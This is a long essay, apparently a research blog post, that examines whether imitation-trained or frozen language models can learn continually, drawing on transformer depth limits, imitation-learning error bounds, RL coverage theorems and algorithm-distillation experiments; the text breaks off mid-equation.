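He believes, though not very firmly, that language models get most of their ability from imitation. He does not argue for this in the post or define what "most" would mean. The claim is about current models, so it cannot be settled by thought experiments about frozen imitators.

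Byrnes claims in his title that imitation cannot teach a model how to learn continually. The Atari thought experiment supports this for a transformer whose weights stay fixed, but the reasoning depends on the fixed weights and hardly at all on how the transformer was trained. Byrnes accepts this and says his reasoning leads to a broader claim, that no meta-learning can produce a continual learner. Meta-learning is any training meant to make a system better at learning, and he includes RLVR. If he is right, replacing imitation with reward does not solve the problem as long as the model is frozen afterwards.

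A small experiment counts against the most general form of this claim. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* describes a way to train networks to learn a series of tasks in context without forgetting the earlier ones. The resulting algorithm did better than hand-designed ones on Split-MNIST, a standard test in which a system learns to recognise handwritten digits two at a time. Training can therefore produce a continual learner, at least on a small problem. But learning ten digits involves no long build-up of concepts, and the paper lists the need to scale up the method as a limitation.

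Another of the five beliefs is that a model cannot fluently use a large set of connected new concepts until training has put them in its weights. This forecast generalizes the linear algebra prediction. A transformer's calculation has a limited number of steps, which is a reason to expect the forecast to hold, but only experiments can settle whether it does.

Byrnes expects that a closed group of language models will be unable to invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. The argument about frozen models does not apply here because the weights would change, and he agrees that such a process would count as a continual learning algorithm. When a reader mentioned a new system that seemed to make mathematical progress this way, Byrnes replied that it relied on Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before proof checkers existed.

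### Serial depth

The reason to expect trouble with new concepts is the way a transformer calculates. It has a fixed stack of layers, often several dozen, and one run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. At each layer, the model calculates a list of numbers for every token in its input, using the previous layer's results for that token and earlier ones. Information can move up the stack and forward through the text, but never back down the stack. The result for token 12 at layer 7 can affect token 72 at layer 8, but not at layer 4.

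A longer input lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but hardly any more in sequence, where each calculation needs the result of the one before. Byrnes thinks this seriously limits the model's ability to understand new material. The model cannot make progress on eigenvectors until it has some grasp of matrix multiplication, which requires some grasp of matrices, and each stage uses up some of the model's layers.

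Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, define opaque serial depth in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* as the length of the longest calculation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as a chain of thought. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 steps for one of Google's Gemma 4 models with an input of 256,000 tokens. These steps are small, and each layer contains many of them. Even if one update of the deep Q network took only a single step, a million successive updates would exceed this bound.

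However, some long calculations have shortcuts. Adding a million numbers one at a time takes almost a million steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes only 20 rounds of parallel additions. A shallow model could imitate a long learning process if the process had a similar shortcut. Such a shortcut seems unlikely for a deep Q network, because each update depends in a complicated way on the current weights and on the moves they lead to, but the depth limit alone does not rule one out.

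Writing tokens makes the chain longer, because each token chosen at the top of the stack becomes part of the next input at the bottom. A model with 60 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can do a calculation 600,000 layers long. But with a vocabulary of about 130,000, this connection carries at most 17 bits per token, while the model's internal state at that point consists of thousands of numbers.

Literally simulating another network through this connection would take a very large number of tokens. The deep Q network had about 1.7 million weights. Writing them out once, at 8 bits each, would take about 800,000 tokens. Doing so after each of a million updates would take 800 billion tokens, not counting the arithmetic between updates. A practical imitator would need a much shorter way to write down what it had learned.

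### What transformers can compute in principle

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ in one forward pass, without a chain of thought. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve when each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are on and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input.

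The class includes multiplying long numbers and sorting lists. Most theorists believe it excludes many problems an ordinary computer solves easily, such as finding the output of an arbitrary circuit in which each gate may depend on a long series of others. If they are right, no training method could make a fixed-depth transformer solve every such problem in a single pass.

A chain of thought removes this limit if it is long enough. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that the gain depends on how fast the number of written steps grows with the length of the input. Logarithmic growth adds little. According to the summary of the result in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), polynomial growth lets transformers solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues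 (2024) showed that a chain of thought lets even a transformer with a fixed number of layers and lower precision solve sequential problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

Training a deep Q network is an ordinary computation, so some frozen transformer could simulate it with a long enough chain of thought. Byrnes accepts this because a model can in principle emulate any computer through the text it generates. But he considers such a simulation unrealistic, and the model could carry it out without understanding what the emulated computer was doing.

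The theorems do not settle whether he is right about what happens in practice. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training on text or reward would find them. They also describe how the number of steps grows and ignore constant factors, so a method that takes a million times as long as the original program can still count as polynomial. Published text often omits derivations, so training a model to predict it may not teach the model to write the steps it needs.

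### Notes for the early layers

The most detailed reply in the comments is that a model does not have to do all its learning in one forward pass. It can write itself notes, such as where to look first for a certain kind of bug. To learn linear algebra, it could spend many passes working out what a matrix is, then write an explanation that its early layers can process easily. Later passes would have a usable version of the concept after a few layers and could use the remaining layers to work on eigenvectors. The stored activations for the note would do much the same job as changed weights.

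Byrnes answers that the chain of thought is just more text in the input, like an extension of the textbook. On each new pass, the model reads all of it "with fresh eyes" and has the same number of layers to make sense of it. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors in one forward pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. If so, even 10,000 passes would not help, because the model would not understand its own chain of thought.

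An explanation doesn't have to follow the order in which textbooks build up the subject, though this answer assumes it does. Someone can describe an eigenvector without using matrices, as an arrow that a transformation stretches or shrinks but does not turn. A model that knew about arrows and stretching from ordinary text could probably understand this description in one pass. Finding a good explanation can take far longer than reading it, and students now learn in an afternoon ideas that took mathematicians years to work out. Still, the description gives only a first idea of eigenvectors. Using them fluently in a proof takes many more connections between ideas, and a model might not be able to hold enough of those in notes.

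The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning and that text prediction might not produce the necessary skill. Reward training might produce it, although inefficiently. It could teach a model to write several explanations of a concept, notice when one was not helping, and try another. The commenter also argued that much AI research does not need concepts as new as linear algebra once was, because existing ideas in machine learning still leave many easy improvements to find. This would make frozen models more useful for research, but it does not show that they could develop a new field.

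### Is the problem imitation or the transformer?

The commenter davmre argued that the limit comes from the transformer's architecture. A transformer with $D$ layers can do at most about $D$ steps of gradient descent in a forward pass, however long its input. This holds whether the weights came from imitation, reinforcement learning or any other method. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next without turning it into tokens, could in principle keep learning for as long as it ran.

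An imitator might even be able to go on learning for longer than its training examples did. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms apply the same update rule repeatedly, so a network that learned the rule from a thousand updates could perhaps apply it a million times. In a small test, one commenter trained a recurrent network to imitate 50 choices made by UCB, a rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The network kept learning successfully until the 100th choice. But UCB uses only the number of tries and the average payout for each machine, which is very little information compared with what a scientist learns.

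DiffusionGemma, a Google model that writes by refining a draft over several rounds, illustrates how much serial computation an internal connection could add. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* puts the upper bound on the model's opaque serial depth at 608,016 steps if the information passed between rounds is not interpretable. That is about 29 times the bound for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model, but it doesn't show whether training would lead a model to use the extra steps for learning.

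Byrnes agrees that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its internal state could, in principle, use them as the weights of another network and update them at each step. He doubts that training would find this solution, or that it could run without using many orders of magnitude more compute than the learning algorithm it imitated. Even ambitious automated searches for new learning algorithms have covered only about 100 bits of choices, far less than the source code of a learning algorithm contains.

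I think davmre is right about where the limit lies, and the broader claim about meta-learning largely amounts to agreement on this. The argument supports changing the weights during use, or using some equally capable substitute, but it gives no reason to prefer a frozen model trained on reward to one trained on text.

### Imitating a person who goes on learning

Cole Wyeth defended imitation more directly in an exchange with Byrnes, arguing that humans learn, so a model that imitated them accurately over long periods would have to learn too. He agreed that current in-context learning is not good enough, but attributed this to current algorithms and saw no reason in principle why better ones could not imitate a learner.

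To test this view, Byrnes asked whether an imitator that has seen AlphaZero improve from an Elo rating of 0 to 2,500 could continue the process to 3,500, and whether one that has seen human science up to 2025 could go on to make new discoveries. Wyeth thought a future imitator could manage the chess example if it had the same game simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero. Byrnes found both examples implausible. In his view, in-context learning can capture what people work out over seconds, but not over weeks or months.

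The two then discussed what would change the imitator's weights while it worked. If another objective, such as reward, changed them, the system would no longer be learning purely by imitation. Wyeth proposed training a model only to imitate, but so that it learned to update itself as the human would, perhaps through real changes to its weights. Byrnes accepted one version of this in principle. If designers wrote down a family of learning algorithms that included human learning, imitation could find the member that matched a particular person. But designing such a family would already solve much of the problem, and Wyeth agreed that the method needs a great continual learning algorithm to start with.

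Wyeth had long argued that learning without weight updates would not be enough, but found that reasoning from this view had made his predictions about AI worse. He now leans towards betting that small changes will be enough, such as occasionally fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the argument about frozen models does not rule it out. To object, Byrnes has to rely on his separate forecast that language models will not manage to train useful new concepts into themselves.

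## Mathematical results on imitation and reward

Wyeth and Byrnes discussed whether an imitator could follow a person for years. That depends partly on how small errors build up, which robotics researchers studied before large language models existed. They proved limits on how far an imitator can fall behind its demonstrator on a long task. Later results describe when an imitator can do better than its demonstrators, and what must be in place before reward training can start.

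### Errors that build up

A program that learns to steer by copying a human driver sees only the situations the driver gets into. If it drifts onto the grass, it has no example of how to get back, so it will probably make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

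Here $J$ is the total cost of a run of $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator, and $\hat\pi$ is the imitator. The error rate $\epsilon$ is how often the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's in situations that occur in the demonstrator's runs. $T$ is squared because the imitator can make a mistake at any of the $T$ steps, and each mistake can raise the cost of up to $T$ steps.

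No general bound can do better than this without further assumptions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. Suppose one wrong item makes all the following items wrong until another error cancels it. With an error rate of 0.1%, a learner that always sees the correct previous item makes one mistake in 1,000 steps on average. If it relies on its own previous output instead, it makes about 284, according to the paper's formula.

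DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is their repair. The imitator first learns from the demonstrator's runs. It then acts for itself, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reached with the action he or she would have taken. The imitator trains on all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The guarantee becomes:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

The new error rate $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest that any single policy the learner can represent achieves on the situations collected over $N$ rounds. The factor $u$ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the total loss grows only in proportion to $T$. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the total loss can again grow with $T^2$. The proof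 also assumes a well-behaved loss function and, in its simplest form, unlimited runs in each round.

DAgger requires a demonstrator who knows what to do in every situation the imitator reaches. A driving instructor can tell a learner how to steer back onto the road, but if no mathematician knows how to finish a proof, nobody can label the correct next step. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on situations that its own actions lead to, but it requires only a score instead of a demonstrator.

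Foster, Block and Misra, whose definition of imitation learning appeared earlier, showed in 2024 that ordinary imitation does better than the old bound suggests. They analysed imitators trained with the log loss, the same loss that language models use. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected shortfall in reward is at most about

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

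where $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations, $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task does not appear. A longer demonstration contains more examples, so the error rate per step falls as the number of steps rises, and a slip can never cost more than $R$.

This result assumes that the total reward does not grow with the length of the task, that the set of policies includes the demonstrator's own, and that the learner uses one rule throughout. Learning a separate rule for each step would make $\log|\Pi|$ grow with $T$. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the shortfall generally shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

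Byrnes disputes that the set includes the demonstrator's policy when the task is research. If no setting of a frozen transformer's weights makes it behave like a scientist who keeps learning, the theorem does not apply to it, however many demonstrations it gets. If such a setting exists, the theorem removes one reason to expect imitation to fail over long periods, though training might still not find that setting.

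All these bounds compare the imitator with the demonstrator. Even if the imitator makes no errors, they guarantee only that it does as well as the demonstrator. The bounds allow it to do better but give no reason to expect that it will.

### How an imitator can beat its demonstrators

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) define the term as an imitator earning more reward than the best of the experts who produced its data. They first describe a case where this is impossible. If several experts answer the same kinds of questions equally often and the imitator has unlimited data, it learns the average of their behaviour. Its expected reward is then the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

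The result changes if the imitator samples at a low temperature. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. At normal temperature, the model chooses each option with the probability it learned in training. Near zero, it almost always chooses the most probable option, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

For example, suppose each player in a group finds the best move in a chess position 40% of the time, and their mistakes are spread over a dozen other moves. An imitator at normal temperature also finds the best move 40% of the time, but near zero temperature it plays that move every time. Lowering the temperature can work even with a single demonstrator, if their mistakes are random. But if half the players fall for the same trap, the imitator will always fall for it near zero temperature.

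Zhang and colleagues tested this by training three transformers, each with 50 million weights, on human games from the website Lichess. The training data included the moves as text and the result of each game, but not the rules or the board. The first model learned only from players rated up to 1,000, the second up to 1,300, and the third up to 1,500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models both reached a rating of about 1,500. The gain came mostly from a small share of positions where avoiding a blunder made a large difference.

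The model trained on players up to 1,500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data, since voting helps only when the players make different mistakes. The experiment therefore supports the averaging explanation and shows how quickly this source of improvement can run out.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two ways besides averaging that a model can outperform the experts it imitates. In skill selection, the model learns different subjects from different specialists, so it can beat every one of them on a broad exam. This works if people mostly write about what they know. In skill generalisation, the model combines knowledge from different experts to answer a question that none of them could. This requires training data with varied phrasing and enough examples of facts being combined.

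Skill generalisation comes closest to discovery, because known ideas can combine into something new and useful. But the same paper states that its framework does not cover skill discovery, where the model develops an ability that none of its sources had.

Majority voting is particularly unsuited to finding new concepts because it works by making rare outputs even rarer, and a new concept is by definition rare in the record. A low sampling temperature has a similar effect. It would have made move 37 practically impossible in AlphaGo's model of human play.

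### When checking is easier than finding

Reinforcement learning has an obvious advantage when a verifier supplies information missing from the training text, such as a proof checker's verdict on a new proof. But it often helps even when the reward comes from a model trained on data that the developers could have used to train the policy directly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

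Swamy and colleagues compared two ways of training a language model on pairs of summaries where people had marked the one they preferred. The direct method trains the language model to make the preferred summaries more likely than the others. The other method first trains a reward model on the same pairs, then trains the language model on new summaries that the language model writes and the reward model scores. They proved that both methods give the same result if the optimisation is exact and the reward models can express exactly the same preferences as the language models. The new summaries add no information about what people prefer.

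In experiments on summarising online posts, however, the methods performed differently even with the same starting model, preference data and optimiser. With GPT-4o as the judge, the models trained on their own scored summaries had win rates about 10 to 12 percentage points higher across different amounts of data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which is evidence against the explanation that extra samples simply make the optimisation easier.

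Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference between generating and verifying. Recognising a good summary may require a simpler rule than writing one, just as checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving it. A neural network can learn a simple rule from fewer examples. Reward training searches only among models that score well under such a rule, whereas direct training searches among all models.

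If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is no easier than writing. In one test, the summaries were only two words long, which made them much simpler to write, and reward training improved results by about one percentage point at most. A second test replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human reference. Judging a summary by this score requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. Reward training gave no improvement in this test, although further direct training still helped slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

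These are good tests because the explanation could have failed them, but they cover only summarisation, and the two-word task used GPT-4o's preferences instead of human ones. The idea is more plausible for mathematics, since a short program can check a formal proof that took years to find. In drug testing, the rule for judging a result may also be simple, but applying it is slow and expensive each time.

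### The starting model has to succeed sometimes

An easy check does not help if the model never produces anything that passes it. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi_{\text{best}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

The coefficient is the largest factor by which training must raise the probability of any response $y$ to a prompt $x$. If the ideal model would give a certain proof half the time and the base model gives it once in a million attempts, the coefficient is at least 500,000. It is roughly the number of attempts the base model needs to produce a good response by chance.

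They proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples an algorithm must draw from the model grows at least in proportion to this coefficient, up to a limit that depends on the training settings. An algorithm can avoid this only by checking the reward of a large share of all possible responses. Their construction hides one good response among very many others. The algorithm can either sample from the base model until that response appears or spend exponentially long searching for weights that make it likely.

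Good exploration can reduce the number of rewards needed, but not this computation. Known methods can keep the number of rewards small even when coverage is poor, but nobody knows how to run them efficiently. The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses from the base model and requests rewards mainly where they would add new information. The amount of computation it needs still depends on coverage, but the number of rewards hardly does. This would suit a laboratory where ideas are cheap to generate but expensive to test.

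The drift penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, also limits how much RL can change the model. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the ideal trained model can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. A response that the base model gives once in a billion attempts would then appear at most about once in 45,000. This limit is not permanent, because developers can weaken the penalty or measure drift from a more recent version of the model.

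The lower bound assumes a simplified model whose features stay fixed, much like a network in which training changes only the last layer. It also assumes a single prompt, so the learner has no easier problems to practise on. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a full network trained on many problems could learn to solve one that was initially out of reach. Finding out how often real models do this requires experiments, such as those that measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

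Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that common methods that sample several answers, mark each right or wrong, and adjust the model's weights all optimize an increasing function of $p$, the probability of a correct answer. The basic policy gradient optimizes $p$ itself. Training only on the correct answers approximately optimizes $\log p$. GRPO, a popular method that compares each answer with the others in its group, approximately optimizes $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

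The choice of function affects how much weight hard problems get. At $p = 0.001$, the logarithm multiplies the basic learning signal by 1,000, and GRPO's function multiplies it by about 32. But these are averages over many groups of attempts. In a group of 16 attempts at such a problem, all 16 fail 98.4% of the time. The model then learns nothing from the group, because the basic method multiplies every update by zero, training on correct answers has no examples to use, and GRPO has no difference in reward to use. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no refinement of policy gradient can make progress.

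The result applies to one question at a time, so practice on easier questions may still raise $p$ on the hard one. An engineer can also supply a worked solution, but learning from it is imitation.

Another option is to replace the pass-or-fail reward with a graded one. If the correct answer is known, the reward can be the probability that the model gives it after its chain of thought. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that this reward, called VeriFree, still produces no learning when the probability starts almost at zero. Using the logarithm of the probability keeps a clear difference between one chance in a billion and one in a hundred million. But both versions need a reference answer, which open problems lack.

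### Six steps and one score

Breaking a problem into steps can greatly change these odds. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish outcome-level rewards, which arrive only at the end of an attempt, from step-level rewards, which arrive after each step of the reasoning. With only an outcome-level reward, the learner has to work out which steps contributed to success or failure.

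Suppose a proof needs six steps, and the model finds each one with probability 0.1. If the verifier scores only the finished proof, the chance of success is

$$0.1^6 = 0.000001$$

so the model needs about 1,000,000 complete attempts on average. If the verifier scores each step and the model can keep a correct step before trying the next, it needs about 10 tries per step, or 60 in all. These 60 tries are also single steps, whereas each of the million is a whole proof.

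The calculation assumes that each step has the same chance of success whatever came before, and that the verifier can recognise a correct step. The second assumption is much harder to satisfy in research. A proof checker can confirm that a line follows from the previous ones, but a valid line may still not help prove the theorem.

Imitation can also reduce the number of attempts needed, even without scores for individual steps. If learning from human proofs raises the chance of finding each of the six steps from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance of getting all six right rises from one in a million to 1 in 64, so the model needs about 64 complete attempts instead of a million. RL on easier proofs has the same effect if it makes each step more likely.

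Foster and colleagues prove that, under an extra assumption about the ideal model, the work required by an algorithm that explores one step at a time depends on the coverage of individual steps, not of the whole response. In the six-step example, if the ideal model always takes the right step, the coverage coefficient is 1,000,000 for the complete proof but only 10 for each step.

### How much one result can teach

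Information theory gives another way to measure how little a model learns from rare success. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. A pass-or-fail result with success probability $p$ carries, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At $p = 0.5$ this is 1 bit, the maximum. At $p = 0.001$ it is about 0.011 bits, because the model could almost have predicted the failure. Seeing the correct answer to the same problem would provide about 10 bits at once, since the model had given that answer a chance of one in a thousand.

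In 2025 Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, and Dwarkesh Patel both used this kind of counting to argue that RL is inefficient. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimates that text prediction provides at most 16 bits per token at the start of training and about 3 bits for most of it. He estimates that RL on long reasoning problems provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, and that it could provide less than 1 bit per million tokens for agents working on tasks that take people an hour or more.

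Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn. Partial credit would raise the limit for RL. The bits also differ in value, because success at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely matters. He expects the shortage of information mainly to make RL's gains narrow, so that models become very good at what labs train them on and improve much less at other things. The mathematical results of 2026 are consistent with this, since mathematics is one of the subjects labs use for RL.

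*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why RL often produces large gains within ten training steps, although counting bits suggests that it should be slow. This self-described speculative essay argues that most of the bits in text prediction concern details unrelated to the task, while the reward measures the task itself. As evidence, it reports that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts usually works less well than policy gradient, even though imitation provides a signal for every token.

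This is a good reply to anyone who treats all bits as equal. Twenty bits are enough to pick one option out of a million, so a few bits can make a large difference once the base model has narrowed the options. But according to the essay, Patel is right that the model first needs a reasonable success rate. Developers reach that rate through "mid-training," which is text prediction on data resembling the tasks that RL will later reward, and RL can then make a small, precise change.

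How much computation further progress will take is less certain. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that matching the gain from 100 times more computation during use typically takes 10,000 times more RL training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on how RL scales and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. The coverage theorems do not settle this, because they give limits for simplified learners and do not estimate the computation that real training runs need.

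The one-bit limit also applies only to the pass-or-fail reward. A chemist whose reaction fails can examine what formed instead, and a programming agent can read the error message. The model can use these observations during the attempt, but the basic policy gradient does not train it to predict them. Training it to do so would extract far more information from each failure, with the same log loss used in its initial training on human text.

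## Experiments in imitating learning and research

The bounds on imitation guarantee only that a model will do about as well as the expert it copies. Several research groups have tried to copy the more useful process by which a beginner becomes an expert. They train a model on the full record of a program's learning, including its mistakes, then freeze the model's weights and test whether it can still learn new tasks. Others have tried to imitate scientific research in a similar way, but good records of research are much harder to find.

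### Algorithm distillation

The best-known attempt comes from DeepMind. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran ordinary reinforcement learning programs on thousands of small tasks and saved everything each program saw, did and earned. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records, using the log loss:

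$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

$n$ is the number of tasks, $a_t$ is the program's action at step $t$, $o_t$ is its observation then, and $h_{t-1}$ is its earlier history, including rewards. The history covers several attempts at the task, called episodes. Because the program keeps improving, a model must infer from past episodes how much the program has improved to predict its next action well. Laskin and colleagues hoped that learning to make these predictions would teach the transformer, the "student", the teacher's method of improvement.

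In Dark Room, the player moves around a 9-by-9 grid, sees only its own coordinates, and earns a point for every step it spends on a hidden goal cell. After 20 steps the player returns to the centre, and the goal stays where it was. Dark Key-to-Door hides a key and a door, which gives 6,561 possible tasks, and the student saw fewer than 2,000 of them in training. Watermaze is a three-dimensional arena with coloured walls and a hidden platform. The student trained on 2,000 learning histories for each kind of grid task and 4,000 for Watermaze.

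The frozen student started each new task badly and improved from episode to episode. On the grid tasks it eventually matched RL², a method that uses reward to train a network to learn quickly, and in Watermaze it came within 13% of RL². A second transformer, trained only on the play of finished experts, mostly failed to improve. The student needed an input two to four episodes long to learn a nearly optimal method. It also needed many training tasks. On Key-to-Door, students that trained on 18 tasks or fewer learned nothing on new ones, and the best had trained on 1,212 and 2,424.

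The student also learned from fewer episodes than its teacher. In one test, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of the teacher's 2,000-episode records. The student learned much faster than the teacher, but the teacher's final scores were slightly higher.

### Learning a task or recognising it

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* (2022) that a much simpler ability would explain these results. In Dark Room, the student could follow one rule: if an earlier episode in the input earned a reward, go back to where that happened, and otherwise wander. It only has to find out which of a new room's 81 cells contains the goal, which is about 6.3 bits of information. Key-to-Door requires only 12.7 bits.

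The same rule explains why copying experts failed. Marks points out that the experts always reached the goal, so the rewards in their records hardly varied and training did not teach the student to use them.

The way DeepMind made the grid records adds to the doubt. A hundred copies of the teaching program explored at once and pooled what they learned, but each record followed only one copy. Most of the improvement in a record therefore came from experience the student never saw, so the student could not have been recalculating the teacher's updates. It could still have predicted the improvement by inferring the goal's location. However, the method also worked with records from a single-copy program, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

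One result is harder for Marks to explain. In a task with ten slot machines, the good machines were usually odd-numbered in training and even-numbered in the test. The student still did nearly as well as its teacher, the UCB rule, while RL² did badly. Memorising which machines paid in training would not have helped in the test, so the student seems to have learned part of the rule itself, though UCB is a very simple rule.

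Marks said he would change his mind if a student trained only on Dark Room then learned, in context, to collect keys and unlock boxes. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, distinguishes memorisation, system identification and genuine in-context learning, and stresses that the mix of training histories affects which of these a model acquires. System identification means working out which member of a known family of tasks one is facing, and this is probably what happened in Dark Room. The skill is useful, but it does not lead to new discoveries, much as a doctor who works out which known disease a patient has does not thereby discover a new one.

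### More varied tasks

Later projects tried to make the training tasks less alike. Louis Kirsch and colleagues made many versions of a single task by using random projections to scramble what the student saw and by shuffling what its actions did. They reported that the student could then learn other simple control tasks. A reader offered this as a counterexample to Byrnes's argument about frozen models. Byrnes replied that the teacher in the comparison was suspiciously weak, and that learning faster than the teacher proves nothing. Someone who has watched a friend take an hour to beat the boss in a video game may beat it in five minutes because they have learned how to beat that boss, even though they haven't learned how to learn.

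The reader agreed that the paper's main graph did not show the student doing better than the best play it had seen. The claim about new tasks is still unresolved, but the reader also became less confident in it.

OmniRL, a later system, trained on a large collection of randomly generated worlds and then adapted to standard benchmark tasks it had not seen. This goes further towards answering Marks's objection than anything in the original work, because the test tasks do not come from the same narrow family as the training worlds. But OmniRL handles only tasks with discrete observations and actions, and it did not beat good reinforcement learning programs trained for each task.

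### Stopping the teacher early

In the same discussion, Byrnes proposed a more direct test, which was to run his Breakout thought experiment for real. Researchers would cut off the teacher's records well before the teacher had finished improving, train a student on the remaining records, and see whether the student went on to find strategies missing from them.

There appears to be no published result from this test. Laskin and colleagues trained their teachers until the teachers stopped improving. At test time, they gave the student part of a teacher's record, and the student improved on the play in that record until its own play was nearly optimal. But the student had trained on complete records for other goals, so its training had already included good play. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) extended the method to tasks with continuous actions. Byrnes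 notes that none of the four learning curves in the paper's opening figure shows the student doing better than the teacher it had observed.

Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, showed that the training records need not contain any learning. In the grid tasks, they took a program that knew where the goal was, made it move at random, and gradually reduced the randomness, so that its record looked like a learning history. Students trained on these records still improved over successive episodes on new goals. This makes it less likely that the original students had copied the details of a real learning algorithm.

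In a second experiment, they left some randomness in until the end, so the best play in the records reached only 40% of the optimal score in Dark Room and 50% in the other tasks. The students did far better:

| Task | Best play in the records | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

These students clearly outperformed their teachers, but they may not have discovered anything. If half of a teacher's moves in Dark Room are random choices among the five available and the rest are correct, it makes the right move 60% of the time and each wrong move only 10% of the time. A student that favours the most common move would remove most of the noise, just as the chess models in the previous section removed their teachers' scattered blunders. A learner that researchers stop early has a different weakness, because it may never have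 tried some strategies. If a Breakout player has never tried tunnelling behind the bricks, a student can't learn to tunnel by averaging that player's moves.

Byrnes suspects that students do not go beyond their teachers, because researchers who saw this happen would have made it the main claim of their paper. This is only weak evidence, since in most of these tasks a player who knows where the goal is can do no better than walk straight there. Testing this in Dark Room would therefore prove little, whatever the result.

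Richer games have been hard to use because they take so many steps. Laskin and colleagues avoided Atari because a single game can last thousands of steps, so several games would not fit in the student's input. Many later systems keep only a sliding window of recent experience, which *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) identifies as a serious limitation because the student loses the older part of its history. The Mamba paper uses an architecture whose computing requirements grow only in proportion to the length of the input. If such methods make it feasible to process whole learning histories, Byrnes's test should become practical.

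If the student succeeded, that would be strong evidence against his view, provided the new strategy wasn't in any of the records. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the student might just have been too small or have seen too few histories.

### Adding reward

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, say that plain imitation of mediocre play produces mediocre play, which seems to conflict with the noise experiment. The difference is probably in the data. The artificial histories got steadily better and contained random errors, whereas Dong and colleagues wanted to learn from ordinary records in which nobody need be improving. Their solution is to give each recorded action a weight in the log loss:

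$$w = \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

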